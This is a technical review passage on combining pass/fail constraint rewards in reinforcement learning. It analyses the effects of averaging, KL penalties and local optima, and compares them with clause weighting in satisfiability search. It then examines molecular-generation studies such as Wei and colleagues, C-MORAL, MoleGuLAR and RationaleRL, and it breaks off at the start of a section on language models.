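|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Average of scores of 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 2.6% |
| Average of scores of −1 and +1 | 0.10 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| Sum of scores of 0 and 1 | 1 | 485 million | over 99.9999% |

The sum and the average rank outputs in the same order, so they differ only in the size of the reward relative to the penalty. With 20 constraints, the average is the sum divided by 20, so dividing the penalty's weight, β, by 20 as well removes the difference. With β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0025, the average favours full solutions over outputs that miss one constraint by a factor of e^20, as the sum does at 0.05. The problem arises when a designer keeps adding constraints to an average without lowering β. If β stays at 0.05, meeting one more constraint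 multiplies an output's probability by e^10, or about 22,000, when there are two constraints, but by only 2.7 when there are 20.

If 20 constraints are independent and the reference model meets each one half the time, the best policy under the averaged reward and divergence penalty meets each one 73% of the time. It meets all 20 in only about one output in 526. A policy that always met all 20 would get a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference model would be 20 · log 2, or about 13.9. The penalty would subtract 0.69, leaving 0.31. The untrained reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores higher on this objective.

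A smaller β helps, but it also weakens the penalty's safeguard. In the example with near-misses, β would have to fall to about 0.007 before full solutions got 90% of the combined probability. GRPO avoids much of the dilution because its advantages are the same whether rewards are summed or averaged. In a group of 63 near-misses and one full solution, the full solution has an advantage of 7.9 regardless of the gap in reward, but the policy has to sample it first.

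Dilution may have affected the baseline run of Wei and colleagues. Their published formula has no coefficient on the KL term, so β was 1 if that term is the penalty they describe. Each group had a weight of 1/40, and its score rose by 2 when the molecule got the group right. With β at 1, one more correct group would make a molecule only about 5% more probable relative to the reference model. The penalty was probably weaker in practice, since other runs with it reached nearly the highest possible scores.

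Those runs had several training phases, and after each phase Wei and colleagues replaced the reference model with the newly trained policy, which loosens the penalty. If each phase reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, m phases multiply the original probabilities by exp(m · r(y)/β), the same as one phase with β divided by m. An improvement from repeated training may therefore come partly from a weaker penalty.

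### When repairing one constraint breaks two others

Partial credit can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a poem must have four lines, mention a ship, have eight syllables in every line, end with a rhyming couplet and have "ocean" as its last word. The last two lines of the current draft end with "free" and "sea", so it meets every constraint except the last. An editor fixing it one step at a time might proceed as follows.

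| Step | Constraints met | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Current draft | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Replace "sea" with "ocean", which breaks the rhyme and adds a syllable | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite the third line to end with "motion" | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Remove a syllable from the last line | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

An editor who made one small change at a time, and kept only those that raised the average, would never revise the current draft. The draft is a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change makes it worse even though several changes together would make it better.

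A policy doesn't edit drafts, since it samples a complete poem each time, but it can get stuck for a similar reason. Suppose it makes three independent choices. With probability x it ends on "ocean", with probability y it ends the third line on "motion", and with probability z it shortens the rest of the last line. The first two constraints are always met. The expected number of constraints met is

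2 + x + [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] + [xz + (1 − x)(1 − z)]

The two brackets are the probabilities of a correct rhyme and a correct syllable count. The derivative with respect to x is 2(y + z) − 1, and those with respect to y and z are both 2x − 1. If all three probabilities start at 0.1, all three derivatives are negative, so training on the average makes the required word less probable, and the policy converges to the draft that ends with "sea".

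With an all-or-nothing reward, the expected value is instead xyz, which is 0.001 at the start, and all three derivatives are 0.01. This signal points in the right direction, but it is weak, and it is infrequent because only about 6% of groups of 64 contain the perfect poem. The average gives a strong signal towards the wrong poem. Which reward is better depends on whether partial progress usually leads to a full solution, which a designer may not know in advance.

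The trap depends on the policy as well as the reward. If the policy had a separate logit for every complete poem, the exact expected update would always raise the perfect poem's logit, because no poem has a higher reward and its advantage is therefore never negative. The trap arises when the policy makes its choices independently, because making "ocean" more probable then affects every poem, including the many in which it breaks the rhyme. A language model is between these extremes, because it can choose the last word based on the third line but uses the same parameters for all its outputs.

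Giving the neglected constraint more weight also removes the trap. If "ocean" has a weight of 3 and the other constraints have a weight of 1, the derivative with respect to x becomes 1 + 2(y + z), which is always positive. Once x passes 0.5, y and z start to rise too. The perfect poem has the highest score under either set of weights.

### Equal and unequal weights in logical satisfiability

Computer scientists studied this problem as *satisfiability* long before they trained language models. The task is to assign true or false to each variable in a set so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause, such as "A or not B or C", is a pass/fail constraint, and an assignment that fails any clause is not a solution.

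Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced GSAT, a search procedure that gives every clause equal weight:

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. Flip the variable whose change gives the largest increase in the number of satisfied clauses, even if the best available change is zero or negative.
3. Repeat until every clause is true or the number of flips reaches a limit, then start again from new random values.

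Counting every constraint equally worked well on random formulas. Selman and Kautz (1993) report in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* that the fastest systematic methods could solve hard random formulas with up to 350 variables in about an hour. A version of GSAT that also made random moves solved formulas with 1,500 variables in less time.

Most of that effort went into the last few clauses. On a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the number of unmet clauses fell steadily for only about the first 5% of the search. For the rest, GSAT mostly wandered across plateaus, where the best flip left the count unchanged, and harder formulas had longer plateaus. Selman and Kautz found that starting from better initial values didn't noticeably shorten the search, because it saved only part of the quick initial phase. They concluded that the number of unmet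 clauses is a crude measure of how many flips remain. A near-solution was also of little use in their work on planning, where it described a plan in which blocks changed position with no action to move them.

GSAT did much worse on some graph-colouring problems that a systematic method solved easily. Almost every try ended with the same clauses unmet. The formulas were asymmetrical, and Selman and Kautz explain that many satisfied clauses consistently "out-voted" the few unmet ones. To address this, they gave every clause a starting weight of 1 and, at the end of each try, added 1 to the weight of each unmet clause. The next table shows 1,000 tries of 1,000 flips each on a problem with 200 variables and 2,262 clauses.

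| Unmet clauses at the end of a try | Share of tries, equal weights | Share of tries, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.0% |
| One | 0.2% | 21.3% |
| Five to nine | 9.0% | 30.1% |
| Ten or more | 90.8% | 40.6% |

With equal weights, GSAT never solved the problem, although an assignment with 10 unmet clauses satisfies 99.6% of all clauses. With adjusted weights, it found a solution in 8% of tries and typically solved problems of this kind in a second or two. The same assignments were solutions under both sets of weights, so equal weighting failed here because it misdirected the search.

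Morris (1993) independently developed a similar method in *The Breakout Method for Escaping from Local Minima*. Breakout adds 1 to the weight of every unmet clause whenever the search reaches a local optimum, without waiting for the end of a try. In the poem example, the first increase would give "ocean" a weight of 2, which only balances the loss of the rhyme and the syllable count. The second would raise it to 3, and the editor would accept the change. Morris reports that Breakout almost always found a solution when one existed and was very effective where earlier methods had difficulty. His proof that the search always succeeds covers only an idealised, slower version.

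Later methods refined the weights. Hutter, Tompkins and Hoos, in *Scaling and Probabilistic Smoothing*, examined an algorithm called ESG, which multiplies the weights of unmet clauses at a local optimum and then pulls all weights part of the way back to their mean. The second step, smoothing, gradually reduces the influence of old failures. They compared ESG with Novelty+, a leading method that uses random moves instead of clause weights. These are median results for four of their 14 test problems:

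| Problem | Novelty+: flips | ESG: flips | Novelty+: seconds | ESG: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 250 variables, hard | 1,817,662 | 165,212 | 2.75 | 0.46 |
| Random, 400 variables, hard | 14,419,948 | 3,015,013 | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| All-interval series | 1,332,225 | 13,037 | 4.22 | 0.14 |
| Blocks-world planning, largest | 3,997,095 | 1,432,003 | 16.0 | 38.1 |

ESG needed fewer flips on all 14 problems, but it was faster on only seven because updating the weights took time. Those seven included all five problems labelled hard. Its settings also needed tuning, and the best multiplier ranged from 1.01 to 3 across problems. Hutter and colleagues reduced the update time by smoothing only occasionally, usually after 5% of weight updates, and report that the resulting algorithm outperformed both ESG and Novelty+ on a wide range of problems.

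Random moves can also free a search from a local optimum, so the success of Novelty+ is a reason not to blame equal weights for every stalled search. *Adding New Clauses for Faster Local Search* (Cha and Iwama, 1996) changed the constraints instead, adding clauses that followed logically from an unmet clause and one of its neighbours. The added clauses keep the solutions the same but give the search more intermediate steps to follow. With 200 or more variables, this method took roughly a quarter to a tenth as many steps as simple weighting.

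Local search can't show that no solution exists, however long it runs. *Using the Breakout Algorithm to Identify Hard and Unsolvable Subproblems* therefore combines Breakout, a local search algorithm, with a systematic search. The systematic search starts with the part of the problem that Breakout identifies as hard or impossible, and either solves the problem or proves that it has no solution.

Reinforcement learning methods can also raise the weights of unmet constraints, and methods with Lagrange multipliers do something similar. However, a policy has to keep producing solutions, and each weight change affects all its outputs, whereas a clause-weighting search changes a single assignment and can stop at the first solution.

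### Similar failures without averaging

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from reinforcement learning that some of these difficulties don't depend on averaging. The benchmark simulates a city in which an agent moves resources between demands, one unit of production at a time. The policy receives a set of weights as input and should find the best compromise for those weights. The researchers' agent used PPO with a smoothed form of the Chebyshev rule instead of a weighted sum.

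They designed some problems to cause particular failures and compared their agent with three others, including Pareto Set Learning and PD-MORL. Each score below is the share of the ideal hypervolume an agent achieved, averaged over five random seeds.

| Problem | PPO agent | Pareto Set Learning | PD-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 demands, smooth objectives | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5 demands (problem 2a) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
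| 5 demands, local optima (2b) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 5 demands, unbalanced objectives (2c) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 2 demands, sparse rewards (1c) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The PPO agent did much worse on problems 2b and 2c than on 2a. Problem size can't explain the difference, because all the problems in the table have two objectives and these three have the same number of demands. On 2b, the agent settled on local solutions and missed parts of the Pareto front. On 2c, one objective gave a much sparser signal than the other, and the agent failed to reach that objective's highest values.

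Pareto Set Learning did much better on 2b, which suggests that a local optimum can trap one algorithm and not another. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Jiang, Wang and colleagues tuned the settings of the rival methods separately for each problem. The results also varied widely between seeds. On 1c, the PPO agent's score of 0.28 had a standard deviation of 0.21.

Sparse rewards caused waste as well as missed solutions. Jiang, Wang and colleagues give the example of an objective that is worth nothing until production exceeds five units. The agent should produce either more than five units or none, but it might produce three or four, which uses up resources and earns no reward. A constraint with an all-or-nothing score has the same drawback when meeting it takes several steps.

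Increasing the number of objectives did not by itself cause failure in another experiment by Jiang, Wang and colleagues. Performance stayed fairly stable as they went from 5 to 20 objectives, each of which had its own kind of production and gained value with every unit produced. They measured performance by the share of available resources that the agent used, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy would meet 20 separate thresholds. The result is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which partial credit works well when progress on one constraint doesn't undo progress on another.

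### Introducing constraints in stages

*Curriculum learning* means training on easier tasks before harder ones. With many constraints, the designer can start with a few and add the rest in stages. Suppose there are 20 independent constraints, each met by half of the outputs, and the designer adds them in four stages of five. If the policy fully learns each stage without changing the pass rates of later constraints, then at the start of each stage one output in 32 meets all the constraints added so far. About 87% of groups of 64 outputs then contain at least one such output. Without stages, only about one output in a million would meet all 20 constraints at the start of training.

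Wei and colleagues ranked their constraints by how often the prior met them and began with the easiest. When they added constraint k, they changed the reward to

C(y) = (1 − w) · (average score on earlier constraints) + w · (score on constraint k)

where w is a fixed weight. The earlier constraints stay in the reward so that the policy doesn't forget them, but they share the remaining weight. If w were 0.5 and there were ten earlier constraints, each of those would have a weight of 0.05. This curriculum therefore also changes the weights, and the replacement of the reference model after each phase loosens the KL penalty. Any success it has can't be credited to the order of the constraints alone.

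The main risk is that the policy learns the early constraints too well. Wei and colleagues suggested this as one reason their curriculum reached high scores on two of the five targets without producing molecules that closely resembled them. Suppose two kinds of molecule meet the early constraints. The common kind makes up 90% of the policy's outputs and never meets the next constraint, while the other 10% meet it half the time, so 5% of all outputs meet it at first. Both kinds earn the same reward in the first stage, so the reward doesn't counteract random variation during training, which may reduce the rarer kind's share. If that share falls to 0.1%, only one output in 2,000 meets the new constraint when it is added. Replacing the reference model at that point makes recovery harder, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its narrowed range.

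Starting with the easiest constraints isn't always best either. In the poem example, a policy that first learned the rhyme and the syllable count would probably settle on endings like "free" and "sea", and adding the required word later would leave it stuck in the same way. If it learned to end on "ocean" first, x would be close to 1, and the derivatives for the other two choices, 2x − 1, would be positive. The hardest constraint should come first here because the rhyme and the syllable count have to suit the required word.

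## What happened when molecules had to meet many constraints?

In several molecular studies, policies trained on a plain average or sum of scores missed some of their constraints, and in one study training made the model worse. But most of these experiments changed other things along with the average, so they are weaker evidence against equal weights than their headline results suggest.

### The experiment of Wei, Olarte and Goh

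Wei and colleagues wanted to identify the compounds in complex liquid mixtures made from biomass. Chemists usually compare a substance's measured spectra with a database, which works only if the database contains the substance. A policy that generates molecules to fit the measurements could identify a substance that nobody has recorded.

Their prior was a recurrent neural network, which processes a string one character at a time and carries information forward from earlier characters. It learned from about 1.5 million molecules in the ChEMBL database. The targets came from the same database and were limited to molecules lighter than 200 g/mol that contain only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Only 25,901 molecules, less than 2% of the total, fit this description. The prior's training data probably included the targets, but nothing in it linked them to the constraints.

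Wei and colleagues picked five targets at random. For each one, software computed the mass and checked which of the 20 chemical groups were present. These values stood in for laboratory measurements, so the constraints contained no measurement errors. They then trained a policy for each target in ten ways, the baseline and nine variants:

| Method | Reward | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average over all constraints | 1 phase |
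| Retrain-based fine-tuning (RF) | The same average in every phase | 2, 4 or 6 phases |
| Curriculum fine-tuning (CF) | Easiest constraints first, then one more set in each phase | 2, 4 or 6 sets |
| Curriculum retrain-based fine-tuning (CRF) | As in CF, but with a second round of training on each reward | 2, 4 or 6 sets |

A phase ended when the reward had not improved for 50 iterations. The newly trained policy then became the reference model for the next phase.

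To evaluate a policy, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 strings from it, ranked them by total constraint score (at most 21) and kept the top five. They also measured how similar these five were to the target with a standard comparison of structural fragments, which was not used in training.

The baseline identified none of the five targets. All the other methods beat its top-five constraint scores, and several came close to 21. The curriculum methods were the most consistent, with no significant difference between CF and CRF. Four sets of five constraints worked best. However, the new methods beat the baseline on similarity only for the first three targets.

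The top five of 256 are the best 2% of a policy's outputs, so they show what the policy can produce but not how often. This is a reasonable test for identification, because a chemist can check each candidate against the constraints and discard those that fail. A total above 19 means that all 20 groups are right, since a single wrong group lowers the total by 2 points.

A molecule can meet every constraint and still not be the target. Structural isomers have the same atoms arranged differently, so they always have the same mass and may have the same groups. For the first target, training produced isomers of the right molecule. For the fourth, Wei and colleagues suspect that the constraints were too few or unsuitable to single out one structure. Identifying the target is therefore a stricter test than satisfying all the constraints, and the baseline's failure to identify any target doesn't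 show how many constraints it missed. Its lower constraint scores are the relevant evidence of how well it met them.

The reported number of successes also varies within the paper by Wei and colleagues. The results section lists three of the five targets (the second, third and fifth) as identified, or 60%. The conclusion gives four out of five, which would be correct if the isomers of the first target counted as a success. The abstract gives a success rate of 83% to 100%, but no number of successes out of five gives 83%.

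### Did equal weights cause the failure?

Equal weights can't be the whole explanation, because the RF runs used the same reward as the baseline in every phase and still reached higher constraint scores.

RF differed from the baseline by having several phases. This gave the policy more training and let training resume after the reward had stopped improving. RF also replaced the reference model after each phase, which loosens the KL penalty and so may have offset the dilution from averaging many constraints. Wei and colleagues observed that the share of valid molecules dropped sharply when there were too many phases, which fits this last explanation because the penalty was meant to keep molecules valid.

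Comparing CF with RF is more informative about the curriculum, because both have several phases and both replace the reference model. CF did better overall, but Wei and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck. CF also may not have changed the final weights at all, depending on w, the total weight of the newest constraints, whose value the paper doesn't give. With four sets of five, a w of 0.25 would give all 20 groups equal weights in the last phase, as in the baseline. A w of 0.5 would give each new group three times the weight of an earlier one.

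Wei and colleagues relate the success of sets of five to an earlier finding that an equally weighted reward works well with at most five constraints. Their result doesn't show such a limit, because the reward in the last phase contained all 20 groups. The result suggests at most that five is a good number to add at once.

The fourth and fifth targets led to a more direct test of the weights. Wei and colleagues took policies that had finished the curriculum, looked for constraints that these policies had learned poorly, and continued training on the average of three parts:

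1. the mass score
2. the score on the weak constraint, or the average score if there were several
3. the average score on the remaining groups

With one weak constraint, the mass and the weak constraint each have a weight of 1/3, and each of the other 19 groups has a weight of 1/57. The weak constraint therefore counts 19 times as much as each of those groups. With four weak constraints, each would count four times as much as each of the other 16 groups.

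The top-five scores then rose almost to the maximum, and the molecules became much more similar to the targets. This suggests the weights mattered. Extra training alone probably can't explain the improvement, because CRF also added training without changing the reward and did no better than CF. The refinement resembles clause weighting in satisfiability.

Still, the refinement started from policies that already met most constraints. A test of the original hypothesis would start from the prior, train for a single phase with unequal weights, and compare the result with the baseline. Wei and colleagues didn't report such a test.

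### The influence of the mass constraint

The formula for the baseline run appears to give the mass half of the total weight, although Wei and colleagues first describe the naive method as an equal average over all constraints. Even that weight does not tell us how much influence the mass had, because its score was graded. The intended formula seems to be

mass score = max(−1, 1 − (error/100)²)

with the error in g/mol. In the baseline reward, correcting one wrong group gains 0.05. The table compares this with the gain from removing a carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, about 14 g/mol, from a molecule that is too heavy.

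| Excess mass | Gain in reward | Equivalent number of corrected groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g/mol | 0.130 | 2.6 |
| 50 g/mol | 0.060 | 1.2 |
| 20 g/mol | 0.018 | 0.4 |
| 14 g/mol | 0.010 | 0.2 |

The mass therefore had more influence than any group when a molecule was far too heavy, and less when it was nearly right. Molecules more than about 141 g/mol too heavy all scored −1, so the mass score could not distinguish between them. This is a clear example of the unequal influence that Wei and colleagues suspected, but it comes from the shape of the score, not the weights. The RF runs used the same mass score and still beat the baseline.

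A molecule with the wrong mass can also get a near-perfect total. One that has every group right but is 14 g/mol too heavy gets 20.98 out of 21.

Some of the printed formulas can't be what the program computed. The mass formula has a plus sign before the squared error, so it would reward molecules for having the wrong mass and never reach its floor of −1. The KL term also has the wrong sign, so maximising the printed objective would push the policy away from the prior. The rule for finding weak constraints compares a single group's score, which is at most 1, with half of the maximum total of 21, so every constraint would count as weak.

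The first two are almost certainly misprints, since a program with those errors could hardly have identified three molecules. But they make the baseline run hard to reproduce, and the case against equal weights depends on that run.

### Did earlier researchers use the average?

Wei and colleagues say that earlier work used the equal-weight average, and they cite *Molecular generative model based on conditional variational autoencoder for de novo molecular design* (Lim, Ryu and colleagues, 2018). That citation is wrong, because Lim and colleagues did not use a reward or average constraint scores.

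The model has an encoder, which compresses a molecule into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which learns to reconstruct the molecule from that list. Both also receive five of the molecule's properties: its mass, its number of hydrogen-bond donors, its number of hydrogen-bond acceptors, its polar surface area, and its LogP, which measures how readily it dissolves in oil compared with water. Once the model has been trained on 400,000 molecules, a user can enter five desired values, and the decoder generates molecules to match.

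The results are still relevant because they show how rarely a molecule may meet every constraint, even without averaging. Lim and colleagues counted a molecule as a success only if all five properties were close to the desired values. For each of five known drugs, they gave the model the drug's properties and generated molecules until 100 succeeded. Between one in 330 and one in 890 valid molecules succeeded, depending on the drug. With random values in place of the drug's properties, the rate fell to about one in 7,100 to one in 8,200, so the model was using the properties it was given.

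Lim and colleagues suspect that correlations between the properties partly caused the low success rates. Mass and polar surface area were hard to change separately. When they kept the other four properties at those of the flu drug Tamiflu, they could vary LogP but couldn't raise it above 4. Combining the scores differently wouldn't remove these correlations.

Although the citation is wrong, researchers did average rewards at the time, so Wei and colleagues chose a fair baseline. In *ChemGAN challenge for drug discovery*, Benhenda (2017) trained policies on a drug-likeness measure that earlier researchers had defined as the arithmetic mean of four scores, for solubility, novelty, ease of synthesis and conciseness. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2020) describes reinforcement learning for drug design as maximising the sum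 of predicted property scores.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

*C-MORAL* provides a more direct comparison because it changes the averaging rule but keeps the tasks and the starting model the same. Each of the ten tasks is to edit a given molecule, with three to five properties to consider. Each property that falls short of a standard must improve by at least a set margin Δ, and each property that already meets its standard must stay within Δ of its original value.

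The starting models were language models already trained on examples of such edits. In the test, each model proposed 20 edits for each of 500 molecules per task, and a selection program picked the best one. The success rate is therefore the share of starting molecules for which at least one of the 20 edits met all the property requirements, which is higher than the rate for a single edit would be.

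The following results are averages over five tasks for a model from the Mistral family. "Aligned" means that a formula first converts every property to a score between 0 and 1. The last column gives the average similarity between the edited molecule and the original.

| Training | Averaging rule | Aligned scores | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic mean | No | 24.2% | 0.35 |
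| GRPO | Geometric mean | No | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | Yes | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| Separate standardisation | Arithmetic mean | No | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| Separate standardisation | Soft minimum | No | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| Separate standardisation | Soft minimum | Yes | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean lowered success by 9.5 percentage points under GRPO and by 24.2 points when the algorithm standardised each reward separately. The geometric mean and the soft minimum, which both give more influence to a molecule's weakest score, raised success above that of the starting model.

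Neither the table nor the appendix includes the arithmetic mean with aligned scores. The arithmetic mean did badly on unaligned scores, but the experiment doesn't show how it would have done on aligned ones.

This gap matters because alignment puts the properties on a common scale and also ties each score to a target or permitted range. For a property that needs improving, the aligned score follows an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 at the target. If the steepness of the curve is 5/Δ, as the formula suggests, a molecule scores 0.993 when it beats the target by a full margin and 0.007 when it misses by a full margin. For a property that must stay the same, the score is about 0.99 at the original value and 0.5 at the edges of the permitted range.

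Alignment therefore nearly caps the scores. *C-MORAL* doesn't explain which scores the runs without alignment used. If they were raw property values, a large gain on one property could have made up for failing another, and the model would have received no reward for keeping a property unchanged.

Differences in units can't explain why the arithmetic mean did so badly in the run where each score was standardised separately, because standardising removes them. But standardising doesn't cap a score, so the lack of caps could still be responsible. Each group also contained only four molecules, which makes the estimated spread of each score unreliable.

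The arithmetic mean would probably have worked better on aligned scores, but it could still have rewarded the wrong molecules. A molecule that just reaches all four targets scores 0.5 on each. One that scores 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 fails a constraint but has a higher arithmetic mean. Its geometric mean is only about 0.31, so the acceptable molecule ranks higher by that measure. But if the policy can also produce a molecule that beats all four targets by a full margin, that molecule ranks highest under both means.

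*C-MORAL* describes the fall in similarity as a sacrifice of the molecule's core structure, but the printed reward contains no term for similarity, so the arithmetic mean can't have traded it for gains on another score. More likely, training on the arithmetic mean moved the policy much further from the starting model. This could result from optimizing one uncapped property or from unstable training, and it would explain why success fell as well.

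The appendix offers a different explanation for the failure, that the Pareto front for drug properties is typically concave and the arithmetic mean therefore favours extreme results. But the supporting figure is only an illustration, and the experiments don't measure the front. The appendix also describes GRPO with a plain sum of rewards, while the main text specifies a geometric mean. The sum may refer to the runs with the arithmetic mean, but the appendix doesn't specify this.

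### How much one hard property matters

The detailed results in *C-MORAL* also help separate the effect of the number of constraints from the effect of their difficulty. Four of the ten tasks include activity at the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of schizophrenia drugs. The next table groups the tasks by number of properties and by whether they include D2 activity. It gives the Mistral model's average success before training and after GRPO with the geometric mean and aligned scores.

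| Properties | D2 activity included | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 2 | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 4 | No | 3 | 38.6% | 57.3% |
| 4 | Yes | 3 | 8.8% | 22.1% |
| 5 | No | 1 | 29.6% | 57.0% |

After training, the five-property task had a far higher success rate than the three-property task that included D2 activity. The tasks also differ in other ways, but the pattern holds at both sizes that can be compared. It agrees with the earlier calculation, in which 20 easy constraints were easier to meet together than five difficult ones.

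*C-MORAL* calls half of these ten tasks "out-of-domain", but reinforcement learning covered them all, with 10,000 training molecules for each. The results therefore don't show how well the trained model would handle a new combination of properties.

Benhenda had already found D2 activity hard to learn in combination with another objective. He used ORGAN, a method that adds a second network, the discriminator, to estimate how likely a molecule is to come from the training data. The reward was

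λ · (discriminator's estimate) + (1 − λ) · (predicted probability of D2 activity)

The first term encourages realistic molecules, and λ is its weight. These are the results after 60 rounds of training, from 32,000 generated strings for each setting:

| λ | Valid strings | Average predicted D2 activity | Strings with predicted activity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6% | 0.39 | 7.8% |
| 0.04 | 60.4% | 0.34 | 10.1% |
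| 0.5 | 26.5% | 0.007 | 0.02% |

With equal weights, only six of the 32,000 strings had a predicted activity above 0.8, compared with more than 3,000 when realism had a weight of 0.04. Benhenda concluded that a policy trained on a weighted sum always concentrates on the easiest objective and ignores harder ones. He also noted that difficulty changes over time. Predicted activity grows very slowly when it is near zero, much like the pass rate of the hard constraint in the example with logits.

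The figures support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. The policy did ignore D2 activity at equal weights, but it also produced the fewest valid strings, so it can't have been very good at realism either. Benhenda points out that settings where learning is slow are hard to distinguish from those where it will never begin, so more training might have changed the result.

He also tried using the minimum of the two scores as the reward, so that training would always target the harder objective, but this failed too. Benhenda blames the discriminator, which had learned to tell generated molecules from real ones perfectly, though he gives no figures for this test. If he is right, the minimum can fail when one of its components is a poor training signal.

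His experiments with drug-likeness, the mean of four scores, had a different outcome. After 200 rounds, the average was 0.92 and more than 97% of strings scored above 0.8, compared with 2% in the training data. But the measured diversity of the valid molecules was zero, meaning they were structurally identical by that measure. None of the four scores rewarded variety across the whole set.

### Adding constraints to the same method

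Jin and colleagues measured how success changed as they added constraints. They first required predicted activity against a single protein, GSK3β or JNK3, both of which matter for Alzheimer's disease. They then required activity against both proteins, and finally drug-likeness and ease of synthesis as well. Each method generated 5,000 molecules per task, and a molecule succeeded only if it met every constraint. The table shows four of the five methods.

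| Method | GSK3β | JNK3 | Both proteins | All four constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 47.9% |
| GCPN | 42.4% | 32.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| GVAE-RL | 33.2% | 57.7% | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| RationaleRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.8% |

REINVENT works much like the system of Wei and colleagues. Its success rate barely changed from one constraint to two but fell by half with four. But the number of constraints alone doesn't determine the result. GVAE-RL had a higher success rate for both proteins together than for GSK3β alone, and GCPN's success rate had already dropped to 3.5% with two constraints.

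RationaleRL, the method that Jin and colleagues proposed, did best by changing where the search starts:

1. It takes molecules with known activity against one of the proteins and finds small fragments of them that a predictor still rates as active.
2. It merges fragments for the two proteins and keeps the merged fragments that pass every test. For the task with four constraints, 61 remained.
3. It trains a network to complete these fragments into full molecules, rewarding only molecules that meet every constraint.

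A policy that starts from random molecules would rarely receive this all-or-nothing reward. RationaleRL can use it because its fragments already meet all the constraints, so the network only has to avoid violating them. GVAE-RL has the same kind of network but builds molecules from scratch, and it succeeded 2.1% of the time, against 74.8% for RationaleRL. Jin and colleagues therefore attribute the failures of GCPN and GVAE-RL to sparse rewards.

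The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because no method was tested with two ways of combining the scores. REINVENT's drop to 47.9% could come from summing the scores, from the rarity of suitable molecules or from conflicts between the constraints. RationaleRL's results show that a better starting point can solve much of the problem without rewarding molecules that meet only some of the constraints.

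The success rates also come from predictors, not laboratory tests. A policy can learn to exploit a predictor's mistakes, especially if it produces molecules unlike those the predictor was trained on. On a standard measure of this difference, REINVENT's molecules for GSK3β had a distance of 28.6 from the known active ones, compared with 6.9 for RationaleRL's. Some of REINVENT's near-perfect success with one constraint may therefore be due to predictor errors. *C-MORAL* has a similar weakness because it uses the same predictors for training and evaluation.

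### Alternating between rewards

Another response when training on a sum of rewards gives disappointing results is to train on one property at a time. In *MoleGuLAR*, Goel, Raghunathan and colleagues wanted molecules that would bind strongly to a chosen protein and also have suitable values for other properties. Their proteins were TTBK1, a target for treating neurodegenerative diseases, and the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19.

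The researchers first added up the rewards with every weight equal to 1. When the rewards were for binding strength and a LogP of 2.5, binding improved but LogP missed its target. In another test they added up five rewards, for binding, LogP, drug-likeness, polar surface area and hydration free energy, which measures how strongly a molecule interacts with water. Binding, surface area and hydration energy came out well, but LogP missed its target and drug-likeness was very low.

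Goel and colleagues then gave one property all the weight and switched to another at regular intervals. They report that this produced a higher share of molecules with both good binding and a suitable LogP. They attribute this to each period of training starting from molecules that are already good on the previous property.

If training switched between the rewards after every tiny update, the updates would add up to nearly the same direction as the gradient of the average reward. Any advantage of alternating over averaging therefore has to come from training on each reward for longer, which lets the policy improve one property a lot even if another gets worse for a while. This could move the policy past a point where the averaged gradient is close to zero.

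The method didn't meet every target either. When Goel and colleagues asked for strong binding, a LogP of 2.5 and the maximum drug-likeness of 1, the molecules averaged a LogP of 2.9 and a drug-likeness of only 0.42. With a LogP target of 6, LogP averaged 5.87 but drug-likeness fell to 0.19. That LogP target probably conflicts with the drug-likeness target, since Goel and colleagues give 0 to 5 as the ideal range of LogP for oral drugs.

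They also deliberately tested conflicting targets. Molecules with a larger polar surface area tend to have a more negative hydration energy, meaning a stronger interaction with water. A small area should therefore be easy to combine with a weak interaction, and a large area with a strong one, while the opposite combinations should be hard. The table gives areas in square ångströms and energies in kcal/mol.

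| Targets | Area: target | Area: average result | Energy: target | Energy: average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 70 | 71.6 | −7 | −7.4 |
| Compatible | 120 | 117.3 | −11 | −10.8 |
| Conflicting | 70 | 88.8 | −11 | −10.1 |
| Conflicting | 120 | 99.2 | −7 | −8.4 |

When the targets were compatible, the average area was within 3 square ångströms of its target. In the two cases where they conflicted, it missed by about 19 and 21 square ångströms. The policy also missed the energy target in both cases, and the errors were in the directions expected from a compromise between the two targets. Alternating the rewards produced much the same kind of result as a weighted sum of conflicting scores.

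## Does the same failure appear in language models and driving?

Language models trained on an averaged reward often meet most of a prompt's constraints but miss one. In driving, a summed reward can be higher for a crash than for a safe but slow trip. But averaging also raised the share of prompts for which language models met every constraint, and two direct comparisons with an all-or-nothing reward gave different results about which works better.

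### Share of constraints met and strict success

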